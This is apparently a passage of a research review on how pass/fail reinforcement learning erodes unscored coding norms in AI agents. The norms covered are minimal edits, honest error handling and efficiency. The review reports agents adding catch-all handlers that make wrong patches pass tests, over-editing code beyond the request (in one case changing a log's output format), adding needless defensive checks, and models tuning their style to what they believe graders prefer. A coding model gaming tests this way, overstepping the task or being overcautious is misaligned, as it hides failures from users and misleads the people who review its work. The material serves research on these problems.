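Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the rewards and samples from training whether accepted outputs are wrong, because the training record would look the same either way. The reward curve is equally uninformative about tacit norms. But some norms are much easier to audit than correctness. For example, a developer can count catch-all handlers in the sampled patches with a simple script, though it is hard to know in advance which norms to count.

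### When an unscored quality costs score

The most worrying route is a trade-off, in which keeping a norm uses up resources that could have raised the score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short comment on AI risk. He writes that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

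The word "often" matters because optimization does not push a variable in any direction if the variable has no direct or indirect effect on the score. A neglected variable reaches extreme values when changing it allows a scored variable to improve.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem that formalizes this intuition in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a constraint limits how much of them can be achieved in total. A machine raises a score that depends on only some of the attributes.

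The first result is that if the machine's optimization settles, every unscored attribute ends at its minimum. The proof is that if an unscored attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed capacity to raise a scored one, so the optimization would not have settled.

One of their examples is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. Suppose the score counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below 0. Maximizing the score then gives about 7.1 of each scored attribute and none of the other two. Compared with the best state, the score rises from 10 to 14.1 while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

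The first result doesn't guarantee a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives three conditions under which optimization must push utility below any given level. The first is compactness, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each attribute brings diminishing returns relative to the resources it uses and some technical assumptions are met. The second is that at least one unscored attribute can fall far enough, and the third is that the machine pushes its score to the limit. If compactness fails, a machine can maximize some incomplete score without necessarily causing this loss.

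Pass/fail training of a coding agent fits these conditions badly. The theorem assumes that the score always rises as a scored attribute increases, but a patch that passes every test can't improve its score. Keeping the norm also sometimes takes no extra work. The one-token fix to the log function is both the shortest and the best of the four patches, and the catch-all patch does no better on the three tests.

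Unscored habits compete with passing the tests only when both draw on the same limited resource. For example, developers may cap the number of steps or tokens an agent can use on a task. Steps spent looking for the smallest fix, or checking that a function stays fast on large inputs, are then unavailable for getting the tests to pass. These habits should therefore erode most on hard tasks, where the agent regularly runs out of steps or tokens, and little on easy ones. The theorem doesn't show that this happens with code, but it does indicate what to look for.

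Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the machine keeps every unscored attribute at its starting value, a suitably chosen score can rise only when utility rises. They acknowledge this is hard to arrange when nobody can list the attributes. A KL penalty is a crude substitute because it discourages all kinds of change, including a better algorithm as well as a worse error handler.

### How far training actually moves a model

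All three routes require the model to change, and some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes models less than one might fear. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained the model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. It compared fine-tuning on worked answers with reinforcement learning on a pass/fail reward, without an explicit KL penalty. It then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

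With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks stayed almost unchanged as the model improved on the new one. Fine-tuning on examples reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of the old ability. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much of the old ability was lost. A simple curve relating the two explained 71 percent of the variation in that loss among the language models and 96 percent in a small experiment with images of digits.

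Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which the model learns from outputs it has just generated. An output that the model almost never produces rarely appears in the samples, so training can't raise its probability much. A comparison of four training methods supports this explanation. The two on-policy methods stayed close to the starting model, whether or not they also learned from failures, while the two that used outside examples moved further.

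They also prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the passing outputs gives the distribution closest to that model, in KL divergence, among all distributions that always pass. This is the conditioning that raised the handler's share to just 10.9 percent. Under further assumptions, they conclude that policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy that always passes.

That theorem assumes a suitable set of policies, including one that the model can represent and that always passes. The second half of the habit calculation drops this assumption, because there the model can't learn which patches pass. In the theorem's argument, training also alternates between filtering the outputs and refitting the model to those that remain. But under the plain gradient equations in the drift example, the more common passing patch crowds out the other, which takes the model further from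 its starting point than necessary.

A model can change one habit a lot while staying very close to its starting point overall, as measured by KL divergence. Raising the share of patches with a catch-all exception handler from 10 to 94 percent adds only about 1.96 to the KL divergence of a complete patch, or about 0.002 per token for a patch of 1,000 tokens. HumanEval wouldn't reveal this change, because its tests check only what a function returns.

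*RL's Razor* is evidence that wholesale loss of coding knowledge is unlikely, at least in small models, but it provides much less evidence about a particular habit that helps a model pass. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for the largest models.

Current training methods vary in how much explicit restraint they include. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that most practical methods include a KL term, but that this term only opposes the pressure towards collapse that comes from maximizing expected reward. Some recipes, such as the one Shenfeld and colleagues used, drop the term, so the developer relies on short training and on-policy sampling to preserve unscored habits.

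### What theory predicts for the three norms

A researcher can estimate how selection will act on a habit before training begins by sampling many patches per task from the starting model and comparing the pass rates of patches with and without the habit. The comparison has to be within tasks, because a model may use more exception handlers on harder problems, which would make the handlers look harmful even if they are not. If patches with the habit pass more often, the habit should spread, and it should spread further with a lower β or longer training. If the pass rates are about equal, the habit should change little apart from drift.

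How a pass/fail reward affects the habit of keeping changes small should depend on how thoroughly the tests cover existing features. A large patch has more chances to break something, and tests of existing behaviour, such as those in SWE-bench, would often catch the damage. Suppose two copies of a model train on the same tasks, one graded on all the tests and the other only on those that expose the bug. Excess edit distance, the size of the model's edit minus that of the known minimal repair, should end up lower in the first copy. If it rises equally in both, something other than selection is probably causing the rise.

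Training should make catch-all error handlers more common when the tests check only returned values and a crash counts as a failure. It should make them rarer when enough of the tests give the program damaged input and expect an error, because code that swallows the error then fails. If the same model is trained separately with each kind of test, its use of catch-all handlers should therefore rise in the first case and fall in the second.

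Of the habits the reward does not score, efficiency should change least as long as the test inputs are small, because a quadratic patch passes as easily as a fast one. Passing patches should then run about as fast on large inputs as they did before training, except on tasks where finding a faster method would have used up steps the agent needed. If the tests have a time limit, training should eliminate solutions that exceed it but leave the relative proportions of the others unchanged, however inefficient they are.

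## Keeping changes small

To judge whether a patch changed too much, a researcher has to know how small it could have been. This is hard with real bugs, because the fix a maintainer merged may itself be larger than necessary. Zhu and colleagues therefore created their own bugs. They took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks with correct solutions and tests, and damaged each solution in one or two small ways, such as turning "<" into "<=", reversing a sort or shifting the end of a slice by one. They kept a damaged function only if it failed the original tests. Undoing the damage is then a repair of known size, and half of these repairs change a single token. The functions average about ten executable lines, which makes this the easiest setting for keeping changes small.

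### Measuring the excess

The main measure compares function bodies as sequences of tokens, with comments and formatting removed. The Levenshtein distance between two sequences is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Dividing it by the token count of the longer body gives a number d between 0 and 1. If C is the damaged function, G the minimal repair and M the model's version, then

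excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

In the constructed example, the log function's faulty body has 48 tokens, not counting line breaks and indentation. The one-token fix replaces "<" with "<=", so d(G, C) is 1/48, or 0.02. The catch-all patch makes the same replacement and inserts six tokens, namely "try" and a colon at the top and "except", a colon, "return" and "0" at the bottom. Its body has 54 tokens, so d(M, C) is 7/54, or 0.13, and the excess is 0.11.

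| Patch | Tokens changed | Tokens in the longer body | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token fix | 1 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Catch-all patch | 7 | 54 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Quadratic patch | 21 | 48 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Full rewrite | 37 | 48 | 0.75 | 0 |

The last column, added complexity, is a second measure from the same study. It is the cognitive complexity of the model's version minus that of the minimal repair. Cognitive complexity is a published score that rises with every loop, branch or exception handler, and rises more when these are nested. The measure is meant to catch short patches that make the control flow harder to follow.

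The catch-all patch is arguably the worst of the four, but only the one-token fix has a lower excess edit distance. This metric covers only one norm, keeping changes small, so a patch can score well on it and still be bad.

Developers' judgments follow the measure closely. Zhu and colleagues showed three programmers, each with five to ten years of experience, 100 pairs of passing repairs without saying which model wrote them. Where a majority had a preference, they found the patch with the lower excess easier to review in 95 percent of pairs and more faithful to the original in 97 percent. Added complexity matched their choices only about 70 percent of the time. The researchers knew all three programmers and did not ask them which version was better code.

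### How much models over-edit

In the opening example, where GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines, the function had an off-by-one error at a boundary. GPT-5.4 also added code to check the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve, none of which the five tests required. The researchers gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, each model's median patch inserted between 2 and 60 lines, so the task did not require a large patch.

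The next table lists the newest model Zhu and colleagues tested from each of eight families, at its highest reasoning setting. The last two columns concern an added instruction to preserve the original code.

| Model | Pass rate | Excess | Pass rate with instruction | Excess with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 93.0% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 87.8% | 0.05 |
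| GLM 5.1 | 87.5% | 0.10 | 87.0% | 0.07 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 85.8% | 0.14 | 87.3% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.14 | 87.7% | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.15 | 89.0% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 77.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 83.3% | 0.16 |

The average function has 110 tokens. If its length stays the same, an excess of 0.30 means 33 tokens changed unnecessarily. The developers of these models have all released newer ones, so the figures may not describe current agents.

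The excess varies widely between repairs, which the averages don't show. On a larger set of 2,000 damaged functions, five frontier models produced 8,195 passing repairs. About a third of those were no larger than the minimal repair, a quarter had an excess of 0.3 or more, and 530 (6 percent) had an excess of 0.5 or more.

Neither a larger model nor reasoning reliably keeps edits small. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), larger models generally passed more often, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion to 0.127 at 32 billion. Turning reasoning on made edits slightly smaller for most models that could be compared, but very slightly larger for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 added considerably more complexity when it reasoned.

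Difficulty does not explain the large edits either. Among the kinds of damage that led to the most over-editing, wrong slice bounds had both the highest pass rate (87 percent) and the largest excess (0.35). Zhu and colleagues suspect the cause is ambiguity, because a wrong index can look like a sign that the function lacks checks, and the model then treats all of the surrounding code as possibly wrong.

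### What the large edits contain

GPT-5.5 created categories for the 530 largest repairs, then labelled each repair without being told which model wrote it. A repair could fall into several categories.

- 64.2 percent added broad checks or fallbacks, which also bear on how programs handle errors.
- 63.2 percent rewrote the data flow, solving the task afresh where a local correction would do.
- 34.7 percent changed what the function returns, or its side effects.
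- 23.6 percent added features such as extra plots.
- 3.2 percent added backup resources, for instance a hardcoded word list.

Using a model as the judge is less of a concern here because five models from different developers mostly agreed when they applied the categories to a sample of repairs, though agreement on changed outputs was only moderate. The judge, GPT-5.5, had also written 213 of the 530 repairs. Without those repairs, the share with defensive checks falls to 53 percent and the share with rewritten data flow rises to 70 percent.

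The third category is the most troubling. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to fix a function that logs processor usage, one record per line. Its fix wrote all the measurements as a single JSON array instead. The tests passed, but any program that reads the log line by line would presumably break.

A large edit can also be a legitimate fix that takes a different approach. To see how often, one annotator examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess, without knowing which model had written them. The annotator judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were valid alternatives, and could not decide on four. Unnecessary edits therefore appeared in 82.3 percent of the 96 clear cases. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 89 percent, and perhaps outside that range if another programmer would judge the repairs differently.

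People also disagree about which edits are excessive. In *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, a Hacker News discussion of this research, one programmer recalled the old advice to "refactor as you go", which means tidying whatever code you are working on, but added that people taught this far more often than they did it. If the advice is sound, some of what the benchmark counts as excess is good practice.

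The objection has some force, since competent programmers make different exceptions to the norm of minimality. Google's review guide resolves the conflict by putting the clean-up in a separate change. But the objection applies to few of the edits described above. Refactoring means improving the structure of code without changing its behaviour, and a third of the largest repairs changed behaviour. Refactoring should also make code simpler, but the repairs added complexity on average in all 50 model settings that Zhu and colleagues compared. The rewritten data flows are the best candidates for useful tidying, but the study did not assess whether any of them were improvements.

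### Does reinforcement learning explain it?

Pass/fail training alone does not seem to explain oversized changes. A pass/fail reward does not penalize size, but all the developers in the table use reinforcement learning, and GPT-5.5's excess is still about four times that of Claude Opus 4.7.

Comparisons within model families support the same conclusion. With reasoning off, the excess of Anthropic's models fell from 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.07 for Opus 4.7, while laboratories were probably doing more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 already had an excess of 0.31, although it does not reason before answering and presumably had less reinforcement learning than its successors.

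So reinforcement learning does not by itself make a model over-edit. But a pure pass/fail reward could still encourage over-editing if nothing else in training discourages it. The comparison cannot rule this out, because developers rarely publish what their rewards measure, and Anthropic may have penalized its models for large edits or fine-tuned them on small ones.

### Asking for small changes

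The standard request in the experiment ends with "Fix and complete my function." For the second condition, Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 model settings, the mean excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with a drop in every setting. Added complexity fell by 27 percent. The pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, with gains in 40 of the 50 settings.

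Ten words in a prompt cannot teach a model what a small repair looks like, so the models must already have been able to make smaller repairs. In terms of the inheritance claim, the norm was available to them, but they often didn't follow it by default. This is roughly what one would expect from pretraining on finished files, which seldom show the size of a change.

Two thirds of the excess still remained. Even with the clause, GPT-5.5 had twice the excess that Claude Opus 4.7 had without it. Blunter wording can reduce the excess further. For the small model Qwen3-14B, the original clause cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.074, while a limit of three changed lines cut it to 0.024 without changing the pass rate.

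The word "complete" in the standard request is a weakness of the design. The functions were already complete apart from the bug, so a model asked to complete one might reasonably add something. Some of the over-editing that looks like default behavior may be a response to that word. In the Hacker News discussion, the developer Simon Willison wrote that he had not seen over-editing for quite a while in Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and so wanted to see the prompts. Such products come with standing instructions from their developers, who may already ask for restraint.

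The rise in pass rates also weakly suggests that selection may work slightly against large edits, at least on short functions with decent tests. The clause may instead have raised pass rates by making the models read the existing code more carefully, whatever the size of their edits.

### When the bugs are harder

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) is less encouraging about prompting. Its main set has 5,751 Python programs, each with one to four single-line bugs that language models had inserted. It scores each patch with

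precision = lines in the known fixes of the bugs that the patch repaired / all lines that the patch edited,

recall = bugs that the patch repaired / bugs in the program.

Suppose a program has two one-line bugs, and a model fixes both but edits ten lines. The tests pass and recall is 100 percent, but precision is 20 percent. The actual scoring allows up to two extra lines per bug if the repair depends on them.

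The researchers told all nine models to make minimal edits, and none got above 72 percent precision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76 percent of programs with 40 percent precision, while Qwen3-Coder-480B passed on 70 percent with 66 percent precision. Ranking these two models by pass rate would therefore put the one with less precise edits first.

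These scores are low partly because the researchers removed every program that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. With those programs included, the best precision is 78 percent and GPT-5.1-Codex's is 50 percent.

Without the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 points of precision on a sample of programs, and GPT-5.1-Codex failed to reach 20 percent. The instruction therefore had a large effect in both benchmarks. They seem to differ in how much over-editing remains when the instruction is given, possibly because they use different bugs. In an early pilot for *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, frontier models reached at least 90 percent precision on simple mechanical bugs, which are close to the kind that Zhu and colleagues used. Models asked for a small edit may make one when the fault is obvious but rewrite more when they have trouble locating it. Precision also fell as programs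 got longer and contained more bugs.

In the experiment most relevant to coding agents, models had up to three attempts and, in one version, could see the tests and error messages. Pass rates and recall improved, but precision stayed flat or fell. Claude Code, given the same feedback, reached about 50 percent precision. That fits poorly with Willison's impression, although the programs were deliberately harder than average and he was describing his everyday work.

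*Precise Debugging Benchmark* tests newer models on a smaller set of longer bugs, about half of them in real repositories. It reports 78 percent precision for both Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 61 percent for GPT-5.5. Yet GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often than Opus 4.7, at 84 percent versus 76 percent. These two models rank in the same order on edit size as in Zhu and colleagues' results, but in the opposite order on passing tests.

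### Editing someone else's code

An agent in a human repository nearly always works on code it did not write. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether authorship matters in *CROCODIL*. They collected functions from pull requests to open-source Rust projects and had five models each write a version of the original function from a description. They kept versions that passed the tests and did not closely resemble the human code. Each model then applied the pull request's change to every version, including its own.

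The smallest sufficient edit is not known here, so the researchers scaled the five edits to each function from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest). The four open-weight models made smaller edits to their own code than to others' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. For example, Qwen3.5 35B averaged 0.24 on its own code and 0.38 on code by Olmo3 7B, a small open model. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model, showed no such pattern.

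The likely reason is that a model carries its own conventions into code that follows different ones. In one case, Olmo3 7B made the requested change but also renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td". This habit complicates the inheritance claim, because a model may have learned good conventions from human code and still break the norm by imposing them on a project that has others. The experiment did not include edits to the human originals, so applying its results to human repositories is an extrapolation. The models also succeeded in writing different sets of functions, from 79 usable ones for Olmo3 7B to 603 for Qwen3.5, which makes the comparison between authors less reliable.

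Zhong and colleagues also tried a strict prompt that told the model to leave names, control flow and error handling alone wherever possible. Average edit size fell a little on code by three of the five authors and rose on code by the other two. They conclude that prompting cannot keep edits small, but the evidence doesn't support so broad a claim because they tried the strict prompt only on Olmo3 7B. With the ordinary prompt, that model passed all the tests on just 12 to 24 percent of tasks. The models that responded to the clause in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues were nearly all far more capable, and a model has to understand a change fairly well before it can tell what to leave out.

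Zhong and colleagues then trained Olmo3 7B by reinforcement learning with a reward that does charge for size:

reward = 1 / (1 + 0.33 · D_model/D_human) × (0.2·b + 0.4·p_old + 0.4·p_new).

Here D is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1), computed separately for the model's edit and the developer's original edit. In the second factor, b is 1 if the code compiles and 0 otherwise, p_old is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and p_new is the share of previously failing tests that now pass. The two factors are multiplied, so even a tiny edit scores zero if the resulting code neither compiles nor passes any tests.

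A correct edit the same size as the developer's scores 1/1.33, or 0.75. If the model leaves the function unchanged, the first factor is almost 1, and the second is 0.6 if the function still compiles and passes its old tests. Doing nothing therefore scores about 0.6, which is more than a correct edit scores once D_model is about twice D_human. That happens when the edit is only 1.4 times as large as the developer's in both characters and lines.

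Training roughly halved the average edit size. Edits also shrank on tasks that the model solved both before and after training, so the drop did not come only from giving up. The share of edits that passed every test rose on code by the other four models, for instance from 12 to 21 percent on code by Haiku 4.5, but fell from 24 to 20 percent on the model's own code. As one would expect from the arithmetic, the trained model also sometimes failed to make changes that the task needed. It returned the function unchanged in about 20 percent of cases and tended to leave renamings unfinished.

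Fine-tuning on human edits can have a similar drawback. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested models on continuing edits that developers had begun making to AI-written code. Frontier models changed an average of 3.5 lines unnecessarily, compared with 1.5 for models fine-tuned on real developers' edits. However, the fine-tuned models tended to leave the developer's existing changes alone even where they needed more work.

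## Handling errors without hiding them

Nearly two thirds of the largest repairs that Zhu and colleagues examined contained broad checks or fallbacks. Some of these change what the program does when something goes wrong, which matters more than the size of the patch.

The norm is that code should catch an error only where it can deal with it, for instance by retrying a dropped connection or asking the user for another file. Any other error should travel up through the calling code until some part can deal with it or the program stops with a message. A function that has failed should never return an invented value as if it were real. Logging the error before returning one helps whoever reads the log, but the calling code still can't tell that anything went wrong.

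### From a crash to a wrong answer

The two functions below look up a customer's discount, and both contain the same bug.

```python
rates = {"basic": 0, "gold": 15}          # percentage off the price

def discount(customer):
    return rates[customer["tier"]]        # bug: the field is called "level"

def discount_caught(customer):
    try:
        return rates[customer["tier"]]    # the same bug
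    except Exception:
        return 0

discount({"level": "basic"})              # stops with KeyError: 'tier'
discount_caught({"level": "basic"})       # returns 0
```

The plain version crashes for every customer with a message that names the missing field, so a developer would probably find the bug within minutes. The version with the catch-all handler gives every customer a discount of 0, so gold customers pay full price until one complains.

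If the only test uses a basic customer, the handler turns a failing patch into a passing one, because the invented value happens to be correct. The same goes for a test that checks only whether the checkout page loads. A test with a gold customer fails both versions. A test that expects an error for an unknown level fails only the version with the handler. (The plain version passes that test for the wrong reason.) Averaged over many patches, adding a handler therefore changes the pass rate by

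share of patches that pass only with the handler − share that pass only without it.

An advantage of a few points is enough to spread the habit if training runs long or the KL penalty is weak, as the earlier calculation showed. The size of the advantage depends on the tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 81 percent of the Python lines agents added inside error-handling blocks were not run by any test. For Java the figure was 86 percent, compared with 16 percent for ordinary assignments, though the Java sample had only 43 error-handling lines. Tests like these would seldom catch or reward a bad handler, because a handler that never runs can't change a result. Training tasks may have different tests.

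### The complaint about reinforcement learning

Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known statement of the problem in an October post. He wrote that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case", and asked for better rewards when code raises one. He illustrated the point with an absurdly cautious function for dividing two numbers.

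Other programmers blame the same mechanism as in the discount example. They say reinforcement learning penalizes crashes and failed unit tests, and a handler that returns a default value can avoid both. They also describe milder forms of the habit, such as checking whether an object has an attribute that it always has, or supplying defaults for dictionary entries that should never be missing.

These are observations with a proposed cause, and neither Karpathy nor the others ran an experiment. Karpathy opens his post by admitting he doesn't know what labs do during reinforcement learning. One programmer who replied to him thought Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already much better than its predecessors in this respect.

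### Counts in agent and human code

Parris (2026) comes closest to a matched count in *AIRA*, named for a scanner that reads code without running it. The scanner checks for 13 kinds of concealed or ambiguous failure and leaves two more to human reviewers. Parris ran it on 955 files from a dataset of pull requests by coding agents and 955 files from GitHub pull requests that showed no sign of AI involvement. He matched the groups on programming language and file size.

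| | Agent files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity findings per file | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| in JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| in Python | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| in TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| Failures of the exception-handling check | 263 | 185 |
| Failures of the check on background tasks | 80 | 96 |
| Failures of the check on scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Failures of the check on ambiguous return values | 30 | 32 |

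The headline result is the ratio of 1.8 in the first row, but those findings include problems other than exception handling, so the exception-handling row is more informative. A "failure" there seems to mean a file with at least one finding, because the fallback check produced more findings than failures. If so, 28 percent of agent files and 19 percent of human files swallowed errors somewhere, a ratio of 1.4. A smaller pilot with 300 files per group gave the same ratio (61 to 43), although its human code came from projects inactive since before 2022.

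In the last two rows, agents did not invent values more often than people did. One of those checks looks for return values that make it hard to tell "nothing found" from "something failed", and agents and people had about the same results on it.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The agent files come from 135 repositories, about seven from each, while the human files come from 279, so a few careless projects could strongly affect the agent results. Parris did not match the files on what the software does, and code that uses networks and databases needs more handlers than code that formats text. Python showed no difference in high-severity findings in the pilot, but it had the largest ratio of the three languages in the larger study. Parris also acknowledges that the scanner can't establish who wrote a flagged line and that some flagged handlers are fine in context.

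Other counts lack a comparison group. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examined 302,579 commits written by AI assistants and found 41,374 cases of broad exception handling, 8.5 percent of the problems it identified. Only 9.1 percent of the commits introduced a problem of any kind, so at least nine in ten added no broad handler that the analysis could detect. This is evidence against the idea that models add broad handlers almost everywhere, though many commits are too small to need error handling.

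Human developers swallow errors too, and Yuan and colleagues traced catastrophic failures to careless handlers. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) found 9,749 cases of catching an overly general exception in 221,795 Java functions written by people, or roughly one for every 23 functions. This was among the four most common faults in the human code. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder write functions from the same descriptions. Overly general handlers were not among the main faults they reported for the models, but DeepSeek-Coder's functions often printed an error's trace to the console, a common way of catching an error without dealing with it.

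Some studies report the opposite fault, too little error handling. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) had three small models write scripts for 150 tasks in construction safety. GPT-4o mini included error handling in 3.3 percent of its scripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 21.3 percent and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 23.3 percent, and the study treats these rates as far too low. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) lists missing error handling among the main faults that agents introduced into build files, the scripts that assemble a program from its source code.

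These results can all be true. Agents may handle too few errors in throwaway scripts and build files and too many in application code. A model that adds handlers by habit will often put them in the wrong places.

### When a guard is right

Cautious code is usually defended on the grounds that programs receive bad input, which is true at a system's boundary, where data arrives from users, files, networks or other companies' software. Code at the boundary should check everything it receives so that code further in can rely on those checks. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) gives coding agents similar instructions. The agent is told to validate at the entry point instead of scattering checks, and to decide deliberately whether the code should raise a specific error or return a documented special value when input is bad. The instructions also warn that a check which rejects valid input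 is a new bug. But they tell the agent to expect hidden tests with inputs well beyond the reported case, so even sensible instructions can link caution to passing tests.

A fallback can also handle an error without hiding it. *AppForge* (2025), a benchmark in which models build Android apps, includes code by GPT-5 that opens a system settings screen. The screen may be missing on some phones, so the code tries another screen and, as a last resort, shows the user an error.

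There is also evidence that agents' programs are robust to bad input. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used Claude Code with Opus 4.8 to write programs comparable to existing human-written ones, then tested both with random input, a method called fuzz testing. The agent's programs failed less often. However, fuzz testing usually counts only crashes and hangs, so a program that swallows every error and prints nonsense would do well. The result therefore doesn't show that agents' programs report errors instead of hiding them.

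Whether a guard is warranted depends on facts about the project. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea, with 200 pairs of tasks in 50 repositories. The two tasks in a pair differ in one fact. For example, the type system may already exclude invalid input in one task, which makes a check for it pointless, but not in the other. Eight models took at least one unnecessary precaution in 11.2 to 58.7 percent of runs, depending on the model and the agent software, even though they had access to the fact that made it unnecessary. The models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at avoiding such precautions. These percentages also cover needless backups, repeated tests and requests for confirmation, so the rate for guards and handlers alone must be lower.

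### Caution that makes no difference to passing

In a follow-up from the same group, *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked why training leaves such caution in place. They replayed successful runs of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and marked the first action that went beyond what the task needed. Typically, the requested test had passed and the agent ran it again, or ran the whole test suite, before submitting. At 316 of the 317 marked points, neither the needless action nor the sensible alternative changed any code in the repository. The study's percentages therefore measure extra checking and can't be used as a count of error handlers.

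The argument about training still applies to error handling. Overcautious runs passed at a similar rate to the others, 97.8 percent against 96.5 percent. When every available action leads to the same result, the choice between them contributes nothing to the expected training update. The same applies to how an agent writes a handler that no test triggers, so the handling can drift, as described earlier, without the reward correcting it.

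Adding the missing criterion to the reward did not help much. In one experiment, researchers trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that learns from differences in reward between several attempts at the same task. They rewarded a run only if it passed and contained no needless or skipped checks. On tasks that did not state how much checking was needed, the share of runs with the wrong amount rose from 59 to 65 percent over 12 rounds, which could be noise.

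The trouble is that long runs offer many opportunities to slip. If a successful run has m such opportunities and the model avoids a slip each time with probability p, the whole run is clean with probability ρ = pᵐ. A group of G attempts contains both clean and unclean runs, and so has something to teach, with probability

1 − (1 − ρ)^G − ρ^G.

If p is 0.7 and the group has eight attempts, the formula gives 63 percent for a run with six opportunities but under 4 percent for one with 15. In the experiment, 71 percent of groups on these tasks had identical rewards throughout. A developer who tried to eliminate catch-all handlers by rejecting every long patch that contains one could run into the same problem.

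The researchers had more success when they trained on pairs of actions taken from the point where a run first became overcautious, which lowered the share from 70 to 59 percent. An early version of this training used only examples that discouraged excess. Oddly, the model then began to add guard code it had not written before on 15 control tasks that called for a plain edit or deletion. Violations on those tasks rose from 0 to 5.9 percent of runs, and returned to 0 when the researchers mixed in examples that discouraged skipping required checks. The numbers are small, but guards evidently can appear as a by-product of training on something else.

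### Three candidate causes

The simplest explanation is that models learned to overuse error handlers from human code. Tutorials often wrap an example in a handler that prints a short message, to keep the example tidy, and production code contains plenty of overly general handlers. A model could pick up the habit from both without being rewarded for it. But older models learned from much the same human code, and the studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini do not show them overusing handlers. Those models wrote single functions and short scripts, so the difference from today's agents may be partly due to the tasks. Newer models may also have picked up the habit from older models' code.

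Post-training also relies partly on people or other models to judge which answer is better, and Parris suggests that these raters penalize a crash more heavily than a wrong or degraded result. Some evaluators do approve of defensive code. *AppForge*, for example, praises GPT-5's null checks and fallbacks as "proactive defensive programming" that goes beyond the requirements. Model raters may also be lenient. When Parris asked a language model to audit two files that had failed a total of 15 checks by his scanner, the model passed all 15, though the scanner may have been wrong about some of them.

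However, the evidence on human raters is mixed. In a study with 20 developers, *ParanoiaEval* found that precautions the facts of the project made unnecessary lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale. A rater who sees a snippet without the project can't know that a check is pointless, and might well give credit for it.

The pass/fail reward has the clearest mechanism of the three explanations, and it fits the timing, since complaints grew after laboratories had scaled up reinforcement learning on code. The coverage figures fit it less well, because most of the error-handling lines that agents add are in places no test reaches. A model could still learn the habit where it is rewarded and carry it over to other code.

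A model might also write handlers because it has come to believe that graders like them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each copy on invented documents that made opposite claims about which coding style the grader preferred, then measured how much the two versions' styles differed. The later the copy, the more its style followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers. This result is an average over defensive coding, quotation marks and a way of writing loops. It suggests that reinforcement learning can make style depend on what a model believes about its grader, so defensive coding could spread even where handlers give no advantage on the tests. The experiment does not show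 that reinforcement learning made o3 more defensive.

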